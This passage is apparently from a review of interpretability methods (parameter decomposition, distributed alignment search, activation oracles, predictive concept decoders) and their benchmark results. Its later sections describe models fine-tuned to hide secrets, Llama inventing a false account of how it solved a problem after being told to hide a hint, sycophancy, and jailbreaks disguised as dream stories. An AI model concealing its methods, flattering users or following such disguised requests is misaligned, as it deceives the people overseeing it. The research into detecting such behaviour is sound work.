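Their causal term takes the latents of two similar tokens from the same sequence, l₁ and l₂, and mixes them in a random proportion λ. If g is the rest of the computation, from the latents to the output scores, the term is

‖g(λl₁ + (1 − λ)l₂) − [λg(l₁) + (1 − λ)g(l₂)]‖²

Mixing the latents should therefore give a mixture of the two outputs. With this term, the SAE's adjective latent had the expected effect on which words came next, although strong interventions also made the text less grammatical.

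The term favors simple effects over large ones. It is zero whenever g is linear, and a latent that has no effect on g's output adds nothing to it. Menon and colleagues found a related bias toward features that the MLP uses, because attention is less linear than the MLP. The SAE learned latents with predictable effects for adjectives, verbs and adverbs, which allow the same kinds of next word wherever they appear. It learned none for nouns, where the possible next words depend on the rest of the sentence. It also learned none in the languages where the network has to keep count. The researchers present the method only as a proof of concept.

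### Adapting the network to the SAE

In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) freeze an ordinary SAE and adjust the network around it. They replace Wx, the product of a weight matrix and its input, with Wx + ABx, and train only A and B, which are thin matrices with relatively few entries. The loss is the KL divergence between the adapted network's predictions with the SAE in place and the original network's predictions without it.

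On published SAEs for Google's Gemma-2 models, adapting the network to the SAE removed between 30% and 55% of the cross-entropy increase caused by inserting it, after training on only 15 million tokens. In a comparison on Gemma-2-2B, training an SAE and then adapting the network took 12 hours to reach a cross-entropy of 2.57, while training an SAE end-to-end took 243 hours. On Llama-3.2-1B, however, end-to-end training eventually reached a lower loss.

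The method could be especially useful for tracing circuits, which often requires SAEs at several layers. The SAEs' errors compound, which is one reason Marks and colleagues kept unreadable error nodes in their circuits. With seven SAEs inserted in Llama-3.1-8B, adaptation reduced the cross-entropy from 7.83 to 2.78.

The drawback is that the SAE now describes a modified network. Chen and colleagues train the modified network to make the same predictions as the original, but it may compute them differently. An auditor of the original model would need separate evidence that the adaptation had not changed the relevant computation.

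### Splitting up the weights

The tools described so far split up a network's activations, while parameter decomposition splits up the weights that compute them. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition. It looks for components that add up to the network's weights, with each component as simple as possible and only a few needed for any one input. For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate which components matter most, keeps the top k, and trains them to reproduce the network's output.

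This is expensive, because every component is as large as the whole network. Researchers also have to choose k in advance, and gradients can be a poor guide to what would happen if a component were missing. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, address these problems by splitting each weight matrix into simpler pieces:

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

Piece c reads one direction, v_c, from the activation and writes another, u_c. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which lets the method handle superposition. Small networks, trained at the same time, predict the causal importance g_c of each piece on the current input, from 0 (removable) to 1 (needed). Training then multiplies each piece by

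m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c

where r_c is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with importance 1 stays whole, while a piece with importance 0 can have any strength from nothing to full. The loss is

(error in the weights) + β₁D₁ + β₂D₂ + β₃ Σ |g_c|ᵖ

The first term is the mean squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the pieces. D₁ measures how much the output changes when the random multipliers apply in all layers at once, and D₂ does the same for one layer at a time. The last term pushes the importances toward zero, so the method marks a piece as needed only if removing it changes the output.

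The random multipliers matter because removing all the unimportant pieces at once can miss pieces that cancel each other out. Suppose one piece adds 3 to the output and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so a method that used only this test could label both unimportant. With random multipliers r₁ and r₂, the output is off by 3(r₁ − r₂). The square of this error averages 1.5, which pushes training to mark the pieces as important.

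Bushnaq and colleagues tested the stochastic method on toy networks. In networks that store 5 features in 2 dimensions or 40 features in 10, the pieces it found matched the true directions almost perfectly, and their lengths were within about 1% of the true ones. The attribution-based method had made its pieces about 10% too short. They then inserted a matrix that leaves its input unchanged into the middle of the 5-feature network. A transcoder could keep dividing such a layer into narrower latents as its dictionary grew. The stochastic method found only the two pieces needed to make up the matrix, while the attribution-based method failed on this network.

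The stochastic method's success is less clear on a third toy network, which uses 50 neurons to compute 100 functions. The researchers did not know in advance how the network's output matrix should divide. The stochastic method treated the matrix as one block, while the attribution-based method had split it into about 100 components. The researchers think the earlier result came from a poor choice of k. But the stochastic method also splits the matrix into roughly 100 pieces if β₃ is too large, so its result depends on that setting too.

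### From toy networks to a language model

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended the stochastic method to small transformers. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues then decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, leaving out only the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. Their main change was to search for the multipliers that cause the largest error, as well as drawing random ones. In the example of the two canceling pieces, the search would keep one whole and remove the other, giving a squared error of 9, compared with an average of 1.5 for random multipliers.

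Their loss has five terms. Two measure the change in output, one under random multipliers and the other under adversarial ones. The third penalizes importance, and the fourth adds a penalty for pieces that are often important, to discourage training from merging unrelated mechanisms into one piece. The fifth penalizes the difference between the original weights and the sum of the pieces.

The decomposition used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available pieces, and an average of 205 mattered at each token. The table shows how well the model predicts text with the remainder removed. The last column shows how far into training the original model reached the same cross-entropy.

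| Pieces in place | Cross-entropy | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces randomly weakened | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

The pieces are less robust to a search for the most harmful way to weaken the unimportant ones. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of this search and 25 after 160 steps, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces still matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues do not aim for complete robustness, because a search can also add up tiny, accidental effects from parts that the model isn't really using. They don't know how much robustness is enough.

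An example with brackets shows why the stricter test is useful, because a small set of pieces preserves the model's output but leaves out most of the computation. Given the text "< u , v", the model predicts a closing ">". A set of 14 pieces gives this prediction when all the others are absent. Two of them clearly matter, since removing both from the original model reduced the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.046. But the set of 14 failed completely when an adversary could partly restore other pieces. For a similar prediction earlier in the same text, a set chosen to withstand an adversary had 162 pieces.

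The same paper compares the decomposition with transcoders trained to preserve the output. When the transcoders read the original model's activations, as they had in training, the best of them increased cross-entropy by 0.18. Transcoders of the same kind increased it by 2.9 to 3.5 when each read activations already altered by the ones before it. Transcoders trained on altered activations did worse on the original activations, because they had learned to compensate for one another's errors. The decomposition increased cross-entropy by 0.32 to 0.42 in every setup, which was worse than the best transcoders under their training conditions but much more reliable when conditions changed.

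This stability probably comes from using pieces of the original layer, with the model's own weights and nonlinearities, whereas a transcoder is a new function that imitates the layer. The approach also works on attention, which has been hard to split up with tools that describe activations. One pair of pieces made the model attend to recent tokens across several attention heads, the parallel units that researchers usually study one at a time.

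Parameter decomposition also seems less prone to feature splitting. When the researchers made eight times as many pieces available, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while transcoders used nearly all the latents they were given. However, different runs don't find the same pieces. When the researchers matched each direction with its closest counterpart from another random seed, the cosine similarity averaged about 0.5 for the pieces, 0.44 for single-layer transcoders trained on the output, and 0.81 for single-layer transcoders trained on reconstruction. Together with the GPT-2 results, this suggests preserving the output alone does not determine a single set of parts. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that many different decompositions might be equally faithful. That is possible, but it would make it harder to say that any one of them shows the model's own mechanisms.

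Splitting the weights into readable pieces also lets researchers edit the model by hand. In one case, they found a piece that is active on the first character of emoticons and changed its output so that the model completed them as surprised faces. The researchers had picked a favorable case, but low-rank training on 947 examples still achieved the same change with fewer side effects. Hand editing could still be useful when there are few examples to train on.

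In parameter decomposition, the pieces and the remainder add up to the original weights, so the method can't discard a rarely used mechanism outright, as an end-to-end SAE can. But training on ordinary text may not give such a mechanism its own piece. The researchers counted a piece as in use only if its average importance was above one in a million, so a mechanism that mattered on fewer than one in a million tokens would look unused. They suggest running the method on a chosen subset of the data, which would help an auditor who already knew which prompts to include.

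## The case for training on interventions

Many dictionaries can keep the network's predictions the same, so an end-to-end SAE's good score is weak evidence about any single latent. Researchers including Atticus Geiger, Zhengxuan Wu and Christopher Potts hold that claiming a network represents a variable, such as the country a city is in, means claiming that changing the representation would change the network's behaviour in a particular way. If this is right, researchers looking for the variable should train their tool on that effect.

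The group calls its framework causal abstraction. A researcher first writes a high-level causal model, which is a short algorithm with named variables and a rule for computing each one. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm always affects the answer in the same way as making the matching change inside the network. This is stricter than requiring the same answers, because two algorithms can agree on every input and still respond differently to a change in an intermediate step.

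### Interchange interventions

To test such a claim, researchers run the network on two inputs, called the base and the source. They then run the base input again, but replace part of an activation with its value from the source run. They make the matching swap in the algorithm and compare its answer with the network's. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) notes that an advantage of this method over adding noise is that the replaced part only takes values it would have on a real input.

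Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example with a tiny network that computes "p and q". The algorithm stores p, stores q, and returns true if both are true. The network receives p and q as numbers x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and computes

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

It answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is positive, which gives the right answer on all four inputs.

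A swap test disproves the obvious guess that h₁ stores p. The base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). In the algorithm, replacing the base value of p with the source value makes both variables true, so the output is "true". In the network, h₁ takes its source value of 0.60 and h₂ keeps its base value of 0.94. The total is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the network outputs "false".

The network does store p, but along the direction (0.94, 0.34), which combines both units. Swapping the component in that direction gives h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28, for a total of 0.08, and the network outputs "true". A researcher who tested only individual units would have wrongly rejected the algorithm.

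### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such directions by training. Let h_b and h_s be the activations from the base and source runs, and let P be a matrix whose k columns are unit vectors at right angles to each other. The patched activation is

h_b + PPᵀ(h_s − h_b)

Pᵀ measures how much the two activations differ along the k directions, and P turns those measurements back into a vector. The rest of the base activation is unchanged. In the example above, P has a single column, (0.94, 0.34).

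The researcher chooses a layer, a token position and k, then builds pairs of inputs and uses the algorithm to work out the answer y* that should follow each swap. Training adjusts P to reduce

−Σ log p(y* | base input, patched activation)

while the network's weights stay frozen. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

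Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on a small network that receives two pairs of objects and has to answer "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The proposed algorithm checks each pair separately and then compares the results. DAS reached an IIA of 100% in the network's first layer, while the best alignment with individual neurons reached 73%. A rival algorithm that stores the identity of the first object scored close to the 50% expected by chance, so DAS did not produce a high IIA for every hypothesis.

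Their second experiment shows that a perfect score doesn't guarantee that the model has computed the algorithm's variables. They trained BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs from it by one word. DAS scored 100% for an algorithm with two variables, one for whether the sentences contain a negation and one for whether the first word implies the second. But they could split the subspace for the second variable almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word. The subspace apparently just stored both words, and BERT may not yet have compared them. In the first experiment, the subspace for "these two objects match" did not split in this way.

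### How DAS differs from a probe

Researchers often group DAS with linear probes because both need supervision. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) point out in *Whose Effect Is It?* that a probe is fitted to the network's states, while DAS is fitted to the effects of an intervention. The rest of the network plays no part in training a probe.

In the earlier worked example, the network never reads the duplicate, but a probe could predict the label equally well from the duplicate or from the number it matches. Choosing the duplicate alone does not lower the training loss for DAS, because swapping the duplicate leaves the output unchanged. The direction DAS learns may still include some of the duplicate.

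### Changing a city's country but not its language

A swap that changes the intended answer may also change others. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built the *RAVEL* benchmark to measure both effects, using cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations.

Suppose a researcher wants to find where the language model Llama2-7B stores a city's country. The base prompt asks which country Paris is in, and the source prompt is a sentence about Tokyo. The researcher replaces the values in the proposed subspace at the last token of "Paris" with those from the last token of "Tokyo", and the model should now answer "Japan". If the researcher repeats the swap with a base prompt that asks what language people in Paris speak, the model should still answer "French". The Cause score is the success rate on the first kind of test. The Isolate score is the success rate on the second kind,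 averaged over all the other attributes. RAVEL's overall score is the mean of the two.

Swapping the whole activation should do well on the first test but badly on the second, because it replaces everything the model has stored about Paris at that point. Ordinary DAS has a milder version of this problem, because its loss rewards only the first. When the researchers swapped the subspace it had found for a city's continent, the city's time zone changed in 62% of cases. They therefore added the second test to the loss:

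(loss on the target attribute) + (average loss on the other attributes)

This version, multi-task DAS, mostly separated continent from language, but neither it nor any of the other four supervised methods tested could separate country from language. Since these methods have different training objectives, the difficulty probably comes from how Llama2-7B stores the two attributes. A clean separation may also be impossible, given how closely a city's language depends on its country.

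### DAS, probes and SAEs compared

The table gives RAVEL scores for Llama2-7B. The researchers tested each method on entities it had not seen in training, and separately on new prompt templates.

| Method | Training signal | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | None | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Variance | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| SAE | Reconstruction and sparsity | 48.6% | 46.8% |
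| Linear probe | Labels | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Mask over neurons | Effects of swaps | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| DAS | Effects of swaps | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Multi-task DAS | Effects of swaps, including side effects | 60.1% | 65.6% |

PCA finds the directions along which activations vary most. The mask learns which individual neurons to swap. The mask and DAS are both trained on causal effects, so the difference between their results suggests that the model stores these attributes in directions that combine neurons.

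The comparison is somewhat unfair to the SAE, because Huang and colleagues chose its latents with a classifier trained on labels. The classifier may have picked latents that carry information about a country without affecting the answer. An SAE also reconstructs activations imperfectly, so swapping latents can introduce other errors, whereas the rotations used by DAS lose no information.

Mueller and colleagues removed the first of these disadvantages in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in April 2025. They trained a mask on the effects of swaps and used it to select SAE latents, principal components or plain neurons. The table shows IIA on Gemma-2-2B, averaged over layers.

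| Method | City's continent | City's country | City's language | Position of the right answer | Carried digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75% | 57% | 62% | 77% | 31% |
| Neurons with mask | 66% | 53% | 54% | 63% | 33% |
| PCA with mask | 63% | 47% | 50% | 52% | 32% |
| SAE with mask | 64% | 49% | 53% | 51% | 32% |
| Whole activation | 48% | 49% | 45% | 44% | 29% |

The fourth column comes from multiple-choice questions. The hypothesis is that the model first works out where the right answer is in the list, then looks up its letter. Suppose the right answer is fourth in the base prompt and second in the source, and the two prompts use different letters. Copying the position from the source should make the model give the second letter in the base prompt, while copying the answer's letter should make it give the source's letter. Researchers can tell the two variables apart because the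 prompts differ in both position and letters.

DAS has an advantage on this benchmark because it is trained to maximize the score. Mueller and colleagues are not surprised that it wins, and treat its results as a target for unsupervised methods. The comparison between SAE latents and neurons is more informative because the same procedure selected both. The SAE latents did no better than neurons on any of these variables, a poor result for a tool meant to find better units than neurons. But this result only covers variables the researchers already had in mind, while SAEs are mainly meant for finding unexpected ones.

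Every method fails in the last column. In 17 + 25, the model should carry a 1 to get 42. If it stores the carried digit separately, swapping in the value from 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry, should change the answer to 32. On Gemma, the results were no better than chance. DAS reached 54% on Llama-3.1-8B, which reads a multi-digit number as one token. A low score could mean that the model doesn't use a carried digit, or that it stores one in a form that DAS can't find.

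*From Directions to Regions* (2026) narrowed the gap with a method that finds its units without a hypothesis. The method describes activations by local regions, each with its own directions, instead of using one dictionary for the whole space. On MIB's multiple-choice and city tasks, it consistently beat the earlier unsupervised methods and often matched the supervised ones. It still needed a hypothesis to choose among the units, because that step used a mask trained on effects. But the result suggests that the weak scores of SAEs do not reflect a general limit on unsupervised tools.

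*CausalGym* (2024) provides more mixed evidence. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts compare methods on 29 language tasks, most of them grammatical. In one, the base begins "The author near the senators" and the source begins "The authors near the senators", so a successful swap makes the model prefer "are" to "is". Each method had to find a single direction, and its score is the change in log odds from the swap, with zero meaning no effect. On the largest model tested, Pythia-6.9B, DAS scored 9.95, a linear probe 3.42 and PCA 1.81.

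Arora and colleagues then ran a control in which the correct answers were arbitrary words, such as "dog" in place of "he" and "give" in place of "she". These words have no connection to gender, so a method that succeeds here is forcing the output rather than finding a mechanism in the model. After they subtracted the control scores, DAS scored 2.48 and the probe scored 3.79. DAS still led 1.84 to 1.38 on the smallest model, but the probe led on every model from 160 million parameters up. Much of DAS's original lead therefore came from its ability to produce whatever output it was trained to produce. Tanyel and Ayvaz also attribute most of the excess effects they measure to the training objective.

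DAS and probes largely agreed on where in the model a swap had the most effect, which makes DAS more credible for locating information. Arora and colleagues used DAS to study how Pythia-1B chooses between "any" and "some" after sentences such as "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed". The information about "No" moves to "that" in the early layers, then to "has", and finally to "landed". Early in training, the model moved this information almost directly to the end of the sentence, and only later did it start passing it through intermediate words.

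### Extensions of DAS

In the original method, researchers must choose the size of the subspace, usually by training DAS several times with different values of k. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns the size along with the rotation. It gives each rotated dimension a learned weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the source value to copy, so the number of searches no longer grows with the number of dimensions. The paper used this method to study Alpaca, an instruction-following language model.

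The choice of token is another problem. Mueller and colleagues tried a few hand-picked positions for each task and compared the scores. HyperDAS, an extension from 2025, uses a second neural network that takes a description of a concept and selects both the token positions and the subspace to swap.

Other researchers have replaced the rotation with a non-linear map. Suppose a model uses a vector's length to store one variable and its angle to store another. No straight direction contains one without the other, but a map that converts the vector to a length and an angle separates them. Kim (2026), in *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models*, gives a general formula, which for a swap is

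f⁻¹( f(h_b) + S( f(h_s) − f(h_b) ) )

Here f is an invertible neural network, and S keeps the chosen coordinates and sets the others to zero. If f is a rotation, this is the same as DAS.

Some evidence suggests that the extra flexibility improves benchmark scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports significant gains on MIB from low-dimensional and non-linear maps, though only one team entered that part of the competition. But a flexible map can also fit false hypotheses about the network, so higher IIA from such a map is weaker evidence. Kim notes that someone still has to choose the position by hand.

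### The need for a hypothesis

The main drawback of DAS is that researchers have to supply the hypothesis and the paired inputs. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls the approach "what-then-where" because researchers decide what algorithm to look for before they start searching. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that a model's concepts may not match those people use for the same task.

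The pairs are also hard to design. They largely determine what a method finds, and Mueller and colleagues warn that obvious ways of sampling them can leave out crucial cases. For MIB, Mueller and colleagues discarded every example on which the model answered the base or source prompt incorrectly. Huang and colleagues similarly concentrated on correct answers. This makes the expected result of a swap clear, but the benchmarks then provide little evidence about how well these methods explain a model's mistakes.

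In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues try to do without the hypothesis. They imagine asking a model to judge from people's biographies whether they earn six-figure salaries. Its answer is usually yes for lawyers and no for painters, but for middle-income jobs it is yes more often for men than for women. This gives four classes of behaviour, for lawyers, painters, middle-income men and middle-income women. Moving from middle-income women to middle-income men requires changing only gender, while moving from middle-income men to lawyers requires changing only occupation.

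Their method assumes that each concept is the only one that has to change between some pair of classes. It compresses each activation into a short vector z and trains z to predict the class. For classes k and l, it also learns a shift δ with only one nonzero entry, and makes

‖z_l − z_k − δ‖²

small for at least some pair of examples from the two classes. They prove that if this assumption holds, and if the concepts determine the behaviour in a roughly linear way, then z recovers the true concepts apart from their order and scale.

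In a test on Llama-3.1-8B, each entry of z was meant to capture either gender or occupation. The method scored 0.86 out of 1 for keeping the two separate, but 0.05 without the constraint on shifts. The two SAE latents that best predicted the behaviour scored at most 0.49. Even when the researchers used the true labels to pick the best SAE latent for each concept, the score was at most 0.76.

However, Goyal and colleagues generated the behaviour in this test from the known genders and occupations, in a way that satisfied their assumption, instead of using Llama's own answers. The method also never changes an activation during training, so it lacks the direct causal evidence that DAS relies on. In a case study of Llama's real refusals, the researchers found two directions that they interpret as harmfulness and topic, but they had no known answer to check this against. Researchers could use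 the method to propose concepts and then test them with interchange interventions.

Another approach is to keep the SAE and make its latents easier to change separately. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, reduce the interference between overlapping directions by adding a penalty to the reconstruction loss:

λ Σ (d_j · d_k)²

where the sum runs over pairs of decoder directions. They then adapt Gemma-2-2B to work with the SAE in place.

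In one demonstration, the researchers replaced the latent for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua" while the model solved a word problem about Mike's letters. The model wrote about Aquaman instead and still reached the right answer, 624. They report that stronger penalties allowed cleaner swaps without reducing accuracy on a test of school mathematics. Training the SAE requires no hypothesis, but the researchers still had to find the latents for names before swapping them. The results apply to the modified model, as with the earlier method of adapting a network to its SAE.

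## The case for predicting behaviour

Researchers at Transluce, an AI research lab, think they can train tools without the hypotheses and paired inputs that DAS requires. They can check a prediction about a network's behaviour just by running the network, so a tool can learn from millions of predictions that nobody had to label.

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (Steinhardt, 2025) describes the plan in three steps. Researchers first pick a task that an AI assistant could do well only by learning something important about the network's internals. They then train the assistant on a large amount of data. Finally, they make what it has learned readable, for example by forcing it through a short list of concepts. On this view, such a list is useful because people can inspect it, whether or not it matches how the network divides up its activations.

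The plan depends on the first step. If an assistant can predict behaviour without learning much about the internals, a good score is weak evidence about the network. Much of the criticism published in 2026 is about this possibility.

### Questions about activations

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026), in *LatentQA*, train a language model, the decoder, to answer questions in English about another model's activations. The decoder starts as a copy of that other model. They replace some of the decoder's input vectors with recorded activations, follow these with an ordinary question, and train the decoder to make the right answer more likely. In the main experiments, the activations came from layer 15 of Llama-3-8B. Earlier methods used a copy without this training, but they were brittle because activations from middle layers differ from the vectors a model normally receives as input.

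The researchers know the right answers because they control the model's instructions. For example, they tell the model to be a pirate and ask it what color the sky is. They then give the decoder the model's activations and ask, "How will the assistant speak?" The correct answer is "Like a pirate". OpenAI's model o1-preview helped write 16,732 such examples. A decoder could answer correctly just by reading the word "pirate" from the activations at that word, so in some examples the researchers supplied only the activations from the question about the sky. These still contain traces of the instruction because attention passes information from earlier tokens to later ones.

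In one test, the model was told to pretend to be a famous person, and the decoder and GPT-4 each tried to identify that person. The decoder received only the activations from the user's messages, while GPT-4 read the whole conversation, including the model's replies. When all 25 candidates were scientists, the decoder beat GPT-4 by 18.7 percentage points. On an easier list, the gap was 2.7 points.

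These training labels only partly reflect the model's behaviour. The model did not always follow its instructions, so Pan and colleagues reworded some prompts and had a stronger model write other conversations in full. In those cases, the decoder learned what a conversation was meant to show, which may differ from what the model under study would have done.

### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders of this kind on a wider mix of tasks, so that they could answer questions unlike those in training. An activation oracle also starts as a copy of the model, but the researchers add each activation to the oracle's own vector instead of replacing it:

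h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's vector at a placeholder token after its second layer, and v is the activation from the model under study. The formula scales every activation to the length of h, so the oracle can accept activations from different layers or the difference between two models' activations.

The training data had about a million examples of three kinds. Some were Pan and colleagues' questions about instructions, and others were yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets, such as whether a review is positive. In the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activations. This last task needs no labels, so researchers can make as many examples as they like from any text. Training an oracle for the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B took only 10 GPU-hours.

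The main tests used models that researchers had fine-tuned to hide something, although the oracles had trained only on activations from the models before fine-tuning. Scores were low, but the prompts did not contain the answers. In a game called Taboo, a model gives hints about a secret word but never writes it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, models had learned facts about 100 fictional people, and the prompt gave only a person's name. The oracles' accuracy averaged about 14% on three open models, compared with 5% for an untrained copy, and reached 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5.

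Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracles often guess wrong and answer even when their confidence is low. An oracle also doesn't explain the mechanism behind its answer.

### The predictive concept decoder

In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) make answers easier to check by passing the activation through a short list of concepts first. The first part of a predictive concept decoder (PCD) is an encoder:

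a′ = W_emb · TopK(W_enc a + b)

In the encoder, W_enc scores the activation a against 32,768 concept directions, TopK keeps the 16 highest scores, and W_emb turns the result back into a vector, a′. The decoder is a copy of the model under study with a small trained adapter. It receives a′ and a question, but never the original activation. The encoder never receives the question, so it can't select concepts to suit a particular answer. Training therefore favors concepts that help with many questions.

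The researchers first train both parts together on web text, using Llama-3.1-8B as the model under study. They cut each passage into three pieces of 16 tokens. Llama reads the first two pieces, the encoder compresses the activations from the second, and the decoder has to predict the third. The loss is

−Σ log p(sₜ | s₁ … sₜ₋₁, a′)

where sₜ is token t of the third piece and a′ stands for the compressed activations at all 16 positions. The decoder never receives the text of the first two pieces, so anything useful in them has to pass through the concepts.

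This loss rewards the decoder for predicting the text of the web page, which may differ from what Llama would have predicted. The researchers also tried training the decoder to match Llama's own predictions, but the results were slightly worse, so most of the training uses the web text as a stand-in for Llama's behaviour.

Nearly a third of the concepts had also stopped appearing among the top 16 by the end of a run on 72 million tokens. The researchers added a term to the loss that moves inactive concepts toward activations that almost triggered them, which kept over 90% in use.

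In the second stage, they freeze the encoder and train the decoder on questions about what Llama assumes about a user, such as whether the user is married. Here behaviour does supply the labels, because the dataset keeps only conversations in which Llama's answers to several questions fit the same assumption. They trained on 78 attributes and tested on two others, gender and age. After pretraining on at least 36 million tokens, the PCD was about as accurate as a LatentQA decoder that received the whole activation. With less pretraining it was clearly worse, so the encoder needs a lot of data before 16 concepts carry enough information.

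### Jailbreaks, hints and injected concepts

Jailbreaks are prompts that trick a model into answering requests it would normally refuse. Huang, Choi and colleagues disguised 50 harmful requests in three ways and kept the prompts that worked on Llama. They gave the PCD the activations from the prompt, without Llama's reply, and asked what the assistant was thinking about. Another model judged whether the answer named the harmful act. For each method, the researchers reported the best result from three ways of asking the question.

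When the request was part of a story about a dream, the PCD named the act 50% of the time. Every other method, including LatentQA and asking Llama itself about the conversation, scored below 30%. The PCD did badly when the disguise split the request into separate words. Removing its bottleneck at test time more than tripled that score, even though the decoder had never trained without it.

The dream prompt states the harmful act in plain words, so a decoder could name the act by recovering the prompt's text, without any information about whether Llama would comply. The PCD did better than LatentQA, which had access to the same text, but this may be because the PCD is better at recovering the prompt's text.

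In the second test, the researchers asked Llama for large prime numbers that it could not produce unaided. They included the answer as a "top-secret shortcut" and told Llama to pretend it had worked the answer out. When they asked whether it had used a shortcut, Llama usually invented a clever method. The PCD was much more likely to reveal the hint. However, it did best without the bottleneck, and LatentQA was a close second. The same doubt applies here, because the prompt describes the shortcut and the request to hide it, and several of the PCD's answers repeat the prompt's wording. The evidence that Llama used the hint comes from a separate check, in which it failed without the hint and succeeded with it.

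A third test avoids this problem. For each of 58 concepts, such as trumpets or the Fibonacci sequence, the researchers subtracted the activations of an unrelated passage from those of a passage about the concept. They added the difference to Llama's activations on the message "Hi." and asked the PCD whether the assistant was thinking about any specific concepts. The PCD named the right concept much more often than LatentQA or Llama did, although it had never been trained on altered activations. The message contained no clue to the concept, so the PCD must have identified it from the activations. But the researchers had added the concept artificially, and one that Llama was using in its computation might be harder to read.

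With longer pretraining, the bottleneck reduced the PCD's performance less, and on injected concepts the PCD eventually did as well with it as without it. With the bottleneck removed, the PCD has the same design as LatentQA but still did better on the jailbreaks, so training with a bottleneck seems to have improved the decoder. But removing the bottleneck also removes the list of concepts that made it possible to check the answers.

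### Tracing an answer to its concepts

To see how the list can help, the researchers gave Llama 50 harmful requests. It refused them, usually citing the user's safety. The researchers then asked the PCD whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself. About half of the PCD's answers mentioned legal liability. In 48 of the 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a description mentioning "legal or formal contexts".

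The researchers count this as independent support because a separate process wrote the descriptions, but it is fairly weak. The same description also lists full stops, so the concept might be active for reasons unrelated to the law. To rule this out, researchers would need to know how often the concept is active on harmless requests.

A second example is more convincing. Llama often gets comparisons such as 9.11 and 9.9 wrong. When the researchers asked which non-numerical concepts the model was considering, the PCD's answers included times and dates about 30% of the time, and date-related concepts were among the most active in over 90% of cases. Earlier work at Transluce had found that suppressing date-related neurons corrects these mistakes. That intervention shows that dates matter to the error, and the PCD's answer agrees with it.

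### Prediction and causation

A tool can predict behaviour from anything correlated with it. Like a probe, a PCD could rely on the duplicate in the earlier example, which the network never reads. Similarly, a concept for legal liability could predict refusals without contributing to them, because harmful requests often involve crimes.

Huang, Choi and colleagues argue that an assistant that succeeds at a task with a verifiable outcome "has necessarily learned something true about the model's internal structure". This seems too strong for a task like predicting the next words, because the preceding text helps a lot. The claim is more plausible for some of the other tasks they propose, such as finding neurons whose removal stops one behaviour without affecting others. Steinhardt also suggests training assistants to predict the results of interventions. These tasks would combine the scale of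 behaviour prediction with a causal test, but the PCD was not trained on them.

LatentQA provides a little causal evidence. Pan and colleagues choose an answer they want from the decoder, such as "No" to "Is the model biased?", and adjust the model's weights to make that answer more likely. Of the methods they tried, only this one reduced measured bias by a statistically significant amount. The decoder's answers must therefore depend on something connected to the behaviour, though the changes to the weights may also have had other effects.

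### Text inversion and vague answers

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tried the published oracles for two Qwen3 models on safety-related tasks. They found two ways an oracle can answer correctly without reading anything deeper from the activations. It can reconstruct the nearby text and answer from that, which is called text inversion. The training makes this likely, because the task in more than half of the examples is to produce nearby tokens. An oracle is also a capable language model, so it can answer from its own knowledge.

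The second problem appeared when they asked oracles whether a Qwen model was hiding information about three topics that are sensitive in China. The oracles detected censorship in 5 of 9 cases when given the model's activations and in 7 of 9 without them. Nine cases are too few to show that the activations hurt detection, but there is no sign that they helped.

The researchers also designed tasks in which reconstructing the text would not help. In one, they took the activations just before the model answered an arithmetic problem and asked the oracle for the number. It kept giving the same few numbers, such as 10 and 12, whatever the problem. In another, the model worked on a puzzle with or without a necessary fact, and the tokens given to the oracle were identical in both versions. The oracle gave the same verdict on whether information was missing in 53 of 54 cases, and it never identified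 the missing fact. This test is fair only if the activations at those few tokens contain the information, which is uncertain.

A third task was to detect sycophancy, which here means changing an answer to suit the user without mentioning this in the reasoning. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a tool scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so chance is 0.5. The oracle reached at most 0.60. A probe reached 0.77, but the researchers tested it on its own training examples.

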